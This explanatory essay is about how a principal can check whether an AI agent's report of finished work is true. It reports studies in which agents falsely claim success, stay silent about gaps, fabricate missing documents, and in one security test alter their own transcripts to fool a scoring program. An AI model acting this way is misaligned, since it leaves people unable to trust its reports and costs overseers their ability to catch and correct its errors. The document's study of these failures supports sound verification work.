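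The classifier also depends heavily on familiar wording. When trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse, it scored below 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field raised the simplest version's score to 0.83. In a small test, Advani had a language model rewrite 50 admissions of failure as confident claims of success, without changing anything the agent had done. This changed the classifier's verdict in 10 cases and the verdicts of two LLM judges in 11 of 45. An agent trained to get past such monitors could presumably mislead them more often.

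On AppWorld, the classifier reached 0.95, but it was separating false successes from failures that the agents had already marked "fail". A principal can identify those marked failures by reading the agent's own verdict. She needs to distinguish true reports of success from false ones, and the AppWorld comparison contained no true ones.

Neither method can replace checking the database. Both infer the result from a record of the conversation and the agent's actions, and the same closing message can follow a refund that went through and one that didn't. The classifier also needs training examples, which Advani had only because a program had already checked the end state of every run. The classifier is most useful for choosing which cases to inspect first. The owner in the invoice job doesn't need it, because a simple program can compare payment numbers directly with the bank's records in a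 few seconds.

### When something blocks the work

An agent that can't do its task can either report the failure or produce something that looks like a result. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* They wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law. Most involved reading a file and answering a question, or downloading a document and analysing it. They then made the tasks impossible by breaking a tool, removing a file or supplying the wrong one. The instructions did not encourage the 11 AI models they tested to lie.

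| What blocked the task | Runs in which the agent did not disclose the problem (average) | Range across the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacked the necessary information | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the document | 72.1% | 30.0–97.5% |
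| The document did not exist online | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the third row, the agents used the similar file and presented its contents as if they came from the right one. In the last two rows, some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the name the user had asked for and analysed it. They did this in 22.3% of the runs without a download tool and in 45.0% of those where the document didn't exist. A user who checked only that the file was in the folder would have missed the fabrication. To detect it, the user would have had to look for the document at its supposed publisher.

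Guo and colleagues call this behaviour "upward deception", after the way employees hide bad news from their superiors. In some of the logs, the agent recorded that it had found no value and then reported a specific number, so it had this information when it wrote the report. Their formal definition requires only that the report makes the work look more successful than it was, and Xu and colleagues later adopted nearly the same one. Guo and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the agents' answers, a much easier task than the one Advani's judges did badly. The researchers had broken the tools themselves and knew that every task was blocked, so GPT-5 mostly had to decide whether the answer admitted the problem, rather than work out whether a refund went through.

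The percentages apply to blocked tasks, and most everyday tasks aren't blocked. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The results of changing the instructions are more useful to a principal, since she can make the same changes.

Many of the reading tasks required an answer in a fixed form, such as a choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of undisclosed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one, 87.5% to 52.5% for another and 95.0% to 72.5% for the third. Agents seem more likely to guess when the form has no space for "I couldn't open the file". Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem also reduced undisclosed failures, from 63.8% to 25.0%, 77.5% to 30.0% and 83.3% to 50.0%.

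In slides for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Guo and colleagues added a test of a "report failure" tool, which lets the agent declare that it can't do the task. When the reading tool was broken, undisclosed failures fell from 92.5% to 25.0%. When the document didn't exist online, they fell from 82.5% to 50.0%, and fabricated files fell from 62.5% to 27.5%. Undisclosed failures fell much less when the agent had no means of downloading the document (97.5% to 87.5%) or could use a similar file instead (52.5% to 45.0%).

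Xu and colleagues intervened while the agent was still working. They trained a small classifier on the internal activity of three language models, and when it indicated a risk of an overstated report, they prompted the agent to review what it had actually done. This reduced such reports by 40.6% on average. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers who rent an AI system over the internet usually don't have.

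The owner can easily give her agent a way to admit failure. The exceptions list partly does this already, and she could also let the agent enter "could not check" for any invoice without losing pay. She should still inspect some of the invoices the agent marks as reconciled, especially where it could have used a convenient substitute for a missing record. For example, if the June statement was missing but the June order book was available, she should inspect the June invoices first.

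## Checking whether the reported work was done

Suppose the owner inspects 50 of the invoices the agent marked as reconciled, and all 50 match the bank statements. Since 900 of the 1,000 invoices matched before the agent started, these 50 may have too, so she still can't tell whether the agent compared them with anything.

The report's accuracy matters even though the books are correct, because the owner didn't know which invoices were wrong when she asked for the checking. If she believes the agent checked all 1,000, she will file her tax return without looking further, and she may give the same agent next year's books, which could contain more errors. The problem is worse when the task is a review, because much of what the agent delivers is a statement about what it didn't find. "No other problems found" reads the same whether the agent read every file or stopped after ten, so the owner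 also has to compare the report with the log.

### Matching claims to the log

She splits the report into claims, as she did for the end state, and looks for each claimed action in the log. She could borrow some of the rules that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. A claim that names a file or a command needs a log entry that names it too. A denial, such as "I didn't change any payment dates", holds if no log entry shows a changed date. A claim about a result, such as "everything now matches the bank", needs a log entry for the comparison that would have established it.

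She then compares the amount of work in the log with the amount the report leads her to believe in.

| Invoices opened, according to the log | Report | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | "I checked all 1,000" | Complete |
| 700 | "I checked 700 and haven't looked at the other 300" | Admits the gap |
| 700 | "I went through your invoices and corrected 88 entries" | Silent about the gap |
| 700 | "I checked all 1,000" | Falsely claims completeness |

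Only the last report is an overclaim. The silent report contains no false sentence, but it would probably leave the owner with the same mistaken belief. She should read the whole report before classifying it, because the agent may admit something in the last paragraph that it seemed to deny earlier.

### Long reviews that agents could have finished

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, researchers from Tara Research, Mila and Cohere sorted AI agents' reports into these four classes. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, deciding whether a payments program is ready for release, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and turning a software team's backlog into a plan. Each task comes with 100 to 519 files.

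Every task in this test was feasible, whereas Guo and colleagues had made theirs impossible. The files for each task were short enough for the eight proprietary models tested to process at once. The instructions did not pressure the agents to cut corners, and included a request to state how they had scoped their review.

The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent had received at least one line that appears in no other file, even in a search result. Seeing the file's name was not enough. The test is lenient, since an agent could get credit for a long file after seeing one line. A program identified the files each agent had touched, and an LLM judge compared them with the agent's report. The researchers later had the judge classify each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases.

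Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. The agent admitted the gap in its report in 152 of those runs, didn't mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. The researchers call the last two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading.

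In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments program, which was true, but it had not looked inside 85 of them. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 reported in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and described the unread ones as the main gap in its review.

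The models differed in how much they read. Claude Fable 5 touched every file in 47 of its 100 runs, Grok-4.6 and GPT-5.6-terra in 18 each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of its 40. Among incomplete runs, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The models also misled in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left a gap, it either admitted it or claimed to have read everything. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 100 runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but did not mention the gap in 54. A principal who looks only for false statements would therefore think Grok-4.6 the most honest model in the test, although 62 of its reports were misleading.

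### What the unread files contained

To find out whether the gaps mattered, the researchers had planted one to four serious defects in each set of files, such as a billing service that stored and gave out full payment-card numbers. They then counted how many the agents failed to report.

| Report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
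| Silent about the gap | 213 | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Falsely claimed completeness | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file (58.2% against 32.4%). But agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete missed the most, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were especially hard to spot. The ratio of 1.8 also mixes easy and hard tasks, so it doesn't measure the effect of the false claim. Detection depended on whether the agent had read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the lines needed to identify them, and 1.8% when they had not. The advantage of an honest report is that the principal knows she still has to look at the rest.

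These rates probably don't apply to easier work. The researchers chose large, nested collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The owner's 1,000 invoices do resemble the tasks in that checking them is long, repetitive work.

### When the agent delegates in turn

Some AI agents can start subagents, which each do part of the job. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers required subagents in 600 runs and forbade them in another 600. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195.

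However, when agents used subagents, the share of misleading reports among the remaining incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The increase came from the Claude models, while the GPT models stayed close to 100% with or without subagents. The number of misleading reports still fell, from 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete. A principal whose agent uses subagents is thus less likely to receive a misleading report, but also less likely to be told about any gap that remains.

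This may be because an agent that delegates becomes a principal itself and has the same difficulty as the owner finding out what its helpers did. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude Opus 5 model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The owner should therefore ask for the subagents' logs too.

### How much of the work a report mentions

OverclaimBench used tasks that its makers had designed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked at 5,851 sessions in which developers had used coding agents on their own projects, with 355,942 logged actions. They measured how much of the log each final report left out:

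omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim in the report refers to) ÷ (all logged actions)

The average omission was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven. The researchers also gave a language model each report without the log and asked it to list the kinds of action the report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored the list with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the list omits real actions or includes invented ones. The average was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

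Both results mostly reflect how short the reports are. A summary is meant to omit things, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich agree that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, each of which could count for only one action. With those numbers, omission can't fall below 1 − 4/59, or about 93%. An agent that truthfully wrote "I read all 240 files" would get credit for reading only one. The second measure has a similar limit. If the language model listed four actions correctly and invented none, it would score only 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or about 0.13.

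A short report can still state its scope accurately. "I checked 700 of the 1,000 invoices" leaves out nearly everything the agent did, but it gives the owner the fact she needs to decide what to do next. The objection also doesn't excuse the reports in OverclaimBench that omitted their scope, since the agents had instructions to describe it. An agent may reasonably search a large collection for likely problems without reading all of it, as long as it tells the principal.

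A sparse report is not much of a warning sign either. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### Claims with nothing behind them

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count how many claims the log supported. Simple rules settled fewer than half of the claims, and a language model judged most of the rest. To test the model, they judged 99 of the same claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. Their verdicts matched the model's on only 56% of these claims. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model judged 66 of the 99 claims to be supported, compared with 36 in the hand check.

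They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall result that 35.3% of claims lacked support. They kept the omission figure because a judge that is too lenient would credit reports with mentioning too many actions, so the true figure could only be higher. The failed check gives the owner a reason to match claims to log entries by invoice number wherever she can, rather than rely on a language model.

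The claims checked by hand included two that the logs did not support. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only searches through the test files and no command that ran a test. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, but its log contained no upload. A reader could easily miss such gaps because the log is full of activity related to the claim.

Comparing an agent's report with its plan can't replace comparing it with the log, because the agent wrote both the report and the plan. On average, agents did not carry out 27.7% of the steps they had announced. In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the further the actions departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). The comparison used only six broad types of action, so it can't show that any particular report was false.

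### Right result, wrong steps

Sometimes the log shows a problem even though the agent reached the required end state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. It differs from the false successes in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, where the end state was wrong. In the invoice job, marking an invoice as paid without looking at the bank statement would be a corrupt success if the invoice had in fact been paid.

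Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The ordinary score for these tasks depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state. The researchers added six conditions, requiring the agent to follow the company's rules, describe them correctly, do what it said it was doing, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. A language model scored each condition 1 or 0. The strict score is the ordinary score multiplied by all six, so a single 0 turns a success into a failure.

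Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one condition. In the shop tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi's from 61% to 27% and Mistral's from 68% to 16%. Someone choosing between Kimi and Mistral by the end state alone would have picked Mistral, which broke the conditions more often.

In one run, the database ended up exactly as it should have, but Kimi made two mistakes in dealing with the customer. It moved him to the right flight but told him the second leg left at 5 p.m., when the airline's system showed 11 p.m. He had also asked for his refund as a travel certificate. When the system rejected that, Kimi switched to a gift card without asking him, although the rules required his consent.

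The range of 27% to 78% includes many failures that were wrong statements about the company's rules or the customer's data, so it isn't the rate at which agents skipped work and pretended to have done it. In the airline tasks, mismatches between what the agent said it would do and what it did made up 18.9% of GPT-5's violations and 2.2% of Kimi's. The strict score also treats a minor misstatement the same as an unauthorised payment. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline cases that the language model had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% for each agent, but this review doesn't measure how many violations the model missed.

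Even a real mismatch between what an agent said and what the log shows may not be the agent's fault. GPT-5 correctly refused to change a customer's ticket, then offered her a new booking on another flight. She accepted, but the program playing the customer ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to book. The log therefore shows that the agent and customer agreed on a booking, but not that the agent tried to make it. Making the booking would also have failed the test, which expected the database to stay unchanged. An owner who finds a missing action should check what happened next in the log before blaming the agent.

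### Asking the agent again

Reading a log takes time, so a principal may prefer to ask the agent, "Did you really check all of them?" The answer is another report, and there is some reason to doubt it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that language models understated their harmful behaviour when asked how they would act in situations described to them, and that their answers had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04). Those questions were about general tendencies, and a model may do better when it can consult the record of a finished task.

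Admissions can be wrong too. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was asked about four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, it confessed to each one 17.5% to 20% of the time. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

Developers can also train a model to answer the second question honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced a method that the company describes as an early proof of concept. After giving its main answer, the model is asked to write a separate confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, explains whether it complied with each, and notes any doubts. During training, the confession is rewarded only for honesty, and an admission doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer.

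In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect this to work even if the judge giving the rewards makes mistakes. Suppose a model faces a hard programming task where an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Training then favours the trick. Denying the trick in the confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model can point out the trick instead, and if the judge accepts such admissions more than 50% of the time, honesty gets the higher reward.

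One experiment used a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence. It learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all such failures.

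In other tests, training had little effect on confessions about good behaviour, which were mostly right already. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to admit that this meant it had failed an instruction, while the untrained version often said it was unsure. An exception was a test of whether models deliberately underperform, where the trained model often admitted that its answers were wrong but didn't say why it had submitted them.

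Barak and colleagues, who developed the confession method at OpenAI, mention several limits. Models confess less reliably when they broke an instruction out of confusion, as when a careless agent wrongly believes it checked every invoice. They may also honestly answer the questions put to them but leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. And a confession comes after the work, so it can't prevent the fault.

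Their argument also works better for admissions than for denials. The owner can check an admission such as "I didn't open invoices 701 to 1,000" in a minute. If the agent says it did everything, she has to check the whole log.

OverclaimBench gives another reason for caution. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, OpenAI had earlier trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. This training differed from confessions, and the models might have done even worse without it. But an agent that admits it can't do a task won't necessarily admit that it stopped halfway through one it could have finished.

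### What a log cannot show

A log is better evidence than a second answer from the agent only if the agent can't write to the log. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of them expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and experimented with altering those transcripts. METR's investigation found clear evidence of faked actions in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The log also has to cover every place where the agent could have done the work. If the agent downloaded the bank statements and compared them with the invoices in a separate spreadsheet, the accounting program's history may contain no record of the comparison.

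Even a complete and genuine log records only that the agent opened a file, not how it interpreted the contents. When agents in OverclaimBench had read every line needed to identify a planted defect, they still failed to report it about one time in six. In 17.8% of the runs in which they opened every file, they read less than half of the lines.

The researchers also gave a model a proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. In some runs, the model restated the step correctly without mentioning the change, then approved the proof. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory without checking the written proof, but they couldn't confirm this.

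A tired bookkeeper can make the same mistake with an invoice from a supplier who charges 450 dollars every month. If this month's invoice is for 540, he may open it, open the bank statement, see the payment of 450 he expected and mark the invoice as reconciled. The log would look the same as if he had compared the amounts properly. To tell whether he did, the owner needs some invoices she already knows are wrong, so she can see whether he reports them.

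## Deciding how much to check

If the owner compared every invoice with the bank statements herself, she would find most of the errors, but she would also have done the job she hired the agent to do. She has to decide which checks are worth her time.

A check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c.

A check is worth doing when p × d × L > c, where p is the probability that the item contains a gap, d is the probability that the check finds a gap if there is one, L is the loss the owner avoids by finding it now, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose 5% of an owner's invoices are still wrong, her check would find 80% of the errors, and each error she finds now saves her 200 dollars. Checking an invoice is then worth spending up to 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8 dollars on. If the check takes ten minutes and she values her time at 30 dollars an hour, it costs her 5 dollars and is worth doing.

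L covers only the loss that an early discovery prevents. The supplier will mention an unpaid bill anyway, so L may be no more than a late fee, but for a bill she paid twice, L can be the whole amount.

The rule applies to one check at a time, so it undervalues the first few. If three of the first ten invoices are wrong, the owner learns that p is probably far above 5% for the others too, and she can send the whole job back. It makes sense to start with a handful of checks even when the rule barely justifies them, and to revise p as the results come in.

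### Which reports to verify

Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) works out which reports are worth verifying when verification costs money. In one application, an investor finances a firm's project, and only the firm knows how much the project earned unless somebody pays for an audit, which always reveals the truth. If the investor's share depended on unaudited reports, the firm would report whatever figure let it pay least. The firm must therefore pay a fixed sum whenever there is no audit, and can pay less only if it is audited.

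Under the best contract of this kind, the firm pays the fixed sum when it does well and faces an audit when it does badly. This resembles an ordinary loan, where the lender examines the borrower's finances only after a default. The same model explains insurance deductibles. Customers bear small losses themselves, so nobody has to spend money verifying them.

In Townsend's model, the reports that need checking are those that would benefit the agent if false. A borrower gains by falsely claiming to have earned too little to repay in full. A bookkeeper paid 1 dollar for each reconciled invoice gains by claiming to have reconciled invoices he hasn't, but has little reason to falsely admit that he left 300 unopened. The owner's checks are less reliable than Townsend's audits, though, so a claim that passes a check may still be false.

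Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than a fixed rule. If a bad report only sometimes leads to an audit, the threat can still keep the firm honest, and both sides save on audits. He gave the timing of bank audits and the selection of tax returns as examples of partly random checking.

### What a random sample reveals

Suppose a share p of all the invoices is wrong and the owner picks n of them at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being correct, so all n are correct with a probability of about (1 − p)^n. The probability that her sample contains at least one error is therefore

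1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 5% of invoices have errors, a sample of 20 will contain at least one error about 64% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 95% of the time. The size of the whole collection hardly matters, so a sample of 60 is nearly as informative about 100,000 invoices as about 1,000. The quality of the check matters more. If the owner overlooks one error in five, her chance of noticing at least one in her 60 invoices falls from about 95% to 91%.

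If she finds no errors in 60 invoices, the same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate. The limit is the error rate p at which a sample of n invoices would be clean only 5% of the time, so she solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 60 invoices, the limit is 3/60, or 5%. The 50 clean invoices she inspected earlier give a limit of 6%, so about 60 of the 1,000 could still be wrong.

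Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because none of their patients has had a complication. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for samples larger than 30. It is slightly too cautious for smaller ones. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages. The rule gives a limit of 15% per page, compared with an exact solution of 13.9%.

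The limit is a cautious upper bound rather than a best guess, so the owner shouldn't use it as p when she decides on further checks. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions later, and recommends combining the sample with what one already knows. If the same bookkeeper has left about 1% of the invoices wrong every year, 60 clean invoices don't justify raising that estimate to 5%. Another check is worth 1.60 dollars at 1%, compared with 8 dollars at 5%.

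*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several limits makes the problem worse. Suppose the owner checks 60 invoices from each quarter and finds no errors. The rule gives a limit of 5% for each quarter, but if the quarters are equally large, the limit for the whole year is about 1.25%, because she has checked 240 invoices without finding an error.

### Rare errors and expensive ones

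A random sample of 60 of the 1,000 invoices is a poor way to find one expensive error, since each invoice has only a 6% chance of being included. If ten of the invoices are for more than 20,000 dollars, over half of all possible samples contain none of them.

The owner should check all ten of those and sample the other 990. Even if only 1% of large invoices are wrong, each check is worth up to 0.01 × 0.8 × 20,000 = 160 dollars when an error would cost her 20,000 dollars. She could also separately group invoices that are more likely to be wrong, such as those for June, when the bank statement was missing.

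Looking where errors are likely does a different job from random sampling. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which deals with reviewing the answers of AI systems, gives a formula for the error rate among the items that nobody reviewed:

remaining error rate = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors among the reviewed items) ÷ (1 − share of items reviewed)

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 invoices are wrong and the owner reviews 200. If she picks them at random, she will find about 10 of the errors, leaving about 40 in the other 800, an error rate of 5%. She can now estimate the overall error rate, but she has corrected only the invoices she reviewed. If she instead picks the 200 most suspicious invoices and they contain 30 of the errors, 20 remain in the other 800, an error rate of 2.5%.

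But the suspicious invoices aren't typical, so she can't use them to estimate the error rate of the others. As a compromise, she could spend most of her time on suspicious invoices and keep 60 checks for a random sample.

### An agent that responds to checks

So far p has been a fixed number, but an agent that expects few checks may skip more of the work. Game theorists study this as an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to arms control in the 1960s, where the question was how often to inspect a country that might be breaking a treaty.

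Suppose the agent can either check an invoice properly or just mark it as reconciled. The table shows how much the agent gains or loses by just marking it, compared with checking it properly.

| | The owner checks | The owner doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does the work | 0 | 0 |
| The agent skips the work | −F | g |

If the owner checks with probability q, an agent that skips the work can expect

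(1 − q) × g − q × F.

Doing the work gives 0, so the agent is indifferent when this expression equals 0. Rearranging gives g = q × (g + F), and therefore

q = g / (g + F).

A bookkeeper who marks an invoice without comparing it saves four minutes, worth 80 cents at 12 dollars an hour. If getting caught leaves him 8 dollars worse off than honest work would have, he loses money on average by skipping when the owner checks more than 0.80/8.80, or about 9%, of the invoices. If it leaves him 20 dollars worse off, the threshold is just under 4%.

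These thresholds assume that a check always exposes skipped work. If a check exposes it only with probability d, the owner has to divide the threshold by d. For example, comparing the books with the bank statements exposes a skipped invoice only if the invoice was wrong, and only about 100 of the 1,000 were wrong at the start. That makes d about 0.1, so she would have to check about 91% of the invoices to deter the bookkeeper. If she can see in the log which invoices he opened, d is close to 1 and checking 9% is enough.

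The owner would also be tempted to stop checking if the bookkeeper always did the work, because her checks would waste money. But if she stopped, he would be tempted to skip again. In the solution of the game, she checks at random and he skips just often enough to make a check worth its cost, which is where p × d × L = c. If a check costs 5 dollars and d × L is 160 dollars, he skips about 3% of the invoices. A harsher penalty lets her check less often, but it doesn't reduce that share unless she profits from the penalty herself.

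She can do better by announcing a checking rate slightly above the threshold and sticking to it, because the bookkeeper's best response is then to do all the work. Avenhaus and his co-authors call this inspector leadership. It works only if the bookkeeper believes she will keep checking even when she no longer expects to find anything.

### Where the inspection game doesn't fit

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applied the model to ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare f if no inspector comes and pays the fine b if one does. His net loss if inspected is b − f, so the threshold g/(g + F) becomes f/b. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, inspectors would have to check 5% of passengers.

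The real figures for Munich were close to this recommendation. The model also predicts that fines will exactly cover the cost of inspections, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that the inspections weren't fully random, because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before an inspection could start. The inspectors also didn't take enough account of differences in how often, when and how long passengers travel. Similarly, an agent that can guess which invoices the owner will open can do those properly and skip the others.

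Avenhaus adds that arms control inspectors have to concentrate on the areas where violators gain most, since violations concentrate there too. A bookkeeper gains most by skipping the invoices that take longest to compare, so the owner should check a larger share of those.

People also respond less sharply than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, start from evidence that people often obey regulations even when inspections are rare. Harrington suggested in 1988 that this may be because regulators treat people differently according to their record. In the experiment, participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, depending on whether past inspections had found them compliant. Their compliance changed with these incentives, but less abruptly than predicted.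 An owner who checks 8% of the invoices when the threshold is 9% therefore needn't expect the bookkeeper to skip everything.

Townsend noted that, in theory, if the penalty can be severe enough, the owner can check with a probability close to zero. But the owner may sometimes accuse an honest agent, for example because the bank recorded a payment a day late. When Avenhaus adds false alarms to his model, honest agents also face an expected loss. A ruinous penalty would therefore give careful bookkeepers a good reason to refuse the job.

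The model fits AI agents badly. An AI agent has no wages to lose and may keep no memory of the last job, so a check by the owner can find a gap without deterring the next one. The agent's developer may still respond by using the results in training or improving the product to keep its customers. The model also doesn't explain an agent that mistakenly believes it checked everything, since the agent didn't choose to skip anything and a penalty can't deter it. For such agents, the owner should estimate p from past work and go back to the cost rule.

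### Planting errors to test the checker

The cost rule requires a value for d, the share of errors that a check finds. The owner can measure it with errors she already knows about. Suppose she makes a copy of the books, changes 20 entries at random, and gives the copy to a checker without identifying the changes. The checker finds 15 of the 20 planted errors and 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the checker found 75% of those too, and the total is about

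30 ÷ (15/20) = 40.

About 10 real errors therefore remain. Software engineers call this method error seeding, and OverclaimBench used planted defects in a similar way to measure what the tested agents overlooked.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. If the checker had found 13 planted errors, the estimated total would have been 46, and with 17 it would have been 35. The owner also has to keep the planted errors out of the books she uses for her tax return.

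A bigger difficulty is that checkers find some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of information from published studies and had a language model compare the table with the studies. The model flagged one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four passages of unrelated text. It missed every swap of two rows or two columns, and it cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best AI reviewer found 27% of the errors planted in 115 scientific papers, one per paper. Another reviewer found 27% of the errors in the conclusions but only 9% of those in the findings.

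If the owner plants only wrong amounts, she learns how well the checker finds wrong amounts. Suppose it finds 75% of those but only half of the real errors, many of which are bills attached to the wrong payment. There would then be 60 real errors, of which it found 30, but she would estimate 40. Planting a mixture that resembles the errors from previous years would help, though she can't plant a kind of error she has never noticed.

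She should also avoid telling the checker how many errors to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports that giving GPT-5.4 the expected number raised its score for reporting the right number of errors from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the actual errors stayed at 0.20. The hint improved identification for some other models. The owner can avoid the problem by matching the checker's findings with her own list one by one, rather than comparing totals.

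### Estimating from two checkers

Two independent checkers can provide an estimate of how many errors remain without any planted errors. Suppose one finds 24 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second checker found half of the errors on the first checker's list. If the second checker also found half of all errors, their 20 errors imply a total of 40. Together the checkers found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32, so they both missed about 8.

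Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes this solution to the mathematician George Pólya, who published it in 1975. Let E be the unknown number of errors, and let the checkers find each error with probabilities r and s. They find about a = rE and b = sE errors. If they work independently, they both find about c = rsE of the same errors. Then

ab / c = (rE × sE) / (rsE) = E,

so the owner doesn't need to know how good either checker is.

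Ecologists use the same calculation, which they call capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They might catch 24 fish in a lake, mark them and let them go. If a later catch of 20 contains 12 marked fish, the lake holds about 40. The marked fish correspond to planted errors, or to the errors on the first checker's list. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, the method was introduced to software inspection in 1992. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the estimate of what they missed helps the team decide whether to inspect it again.

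Here too, a small change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. With 10 shared errors instead of 12, the estimate is 48, and with 14 it is 34. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, therefore prefer a range to a single number.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

The two-checker estimate is reliable only if the checkers find errors independently, and real checkers often don't. Suppose the books contain 60 errors, and 20 of them are of a kind that neither checker can recognise, such as the wrong exchange rate. Among the other 40, the checkers find 24 and 20, with 12 in common. These counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 40, but 28 errors remain instead of 8.

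That difference can change what the owner should do. Suppose a third checker charges 1 dollar an invoice and would find half of the remaining errors, and each error found saves 200 dollars. The first two checkers flagged 32 invoices, which leaves 968. If 8 of those contain errors, checking each invoice again is worth 8/968 × 0.5 × 200, or 83 cents, which is less than the charge, so she should stop. If 28 do, it is worth 2.89 dollars and she should go on, provided the third checker can recognise a wrong exchange rate.

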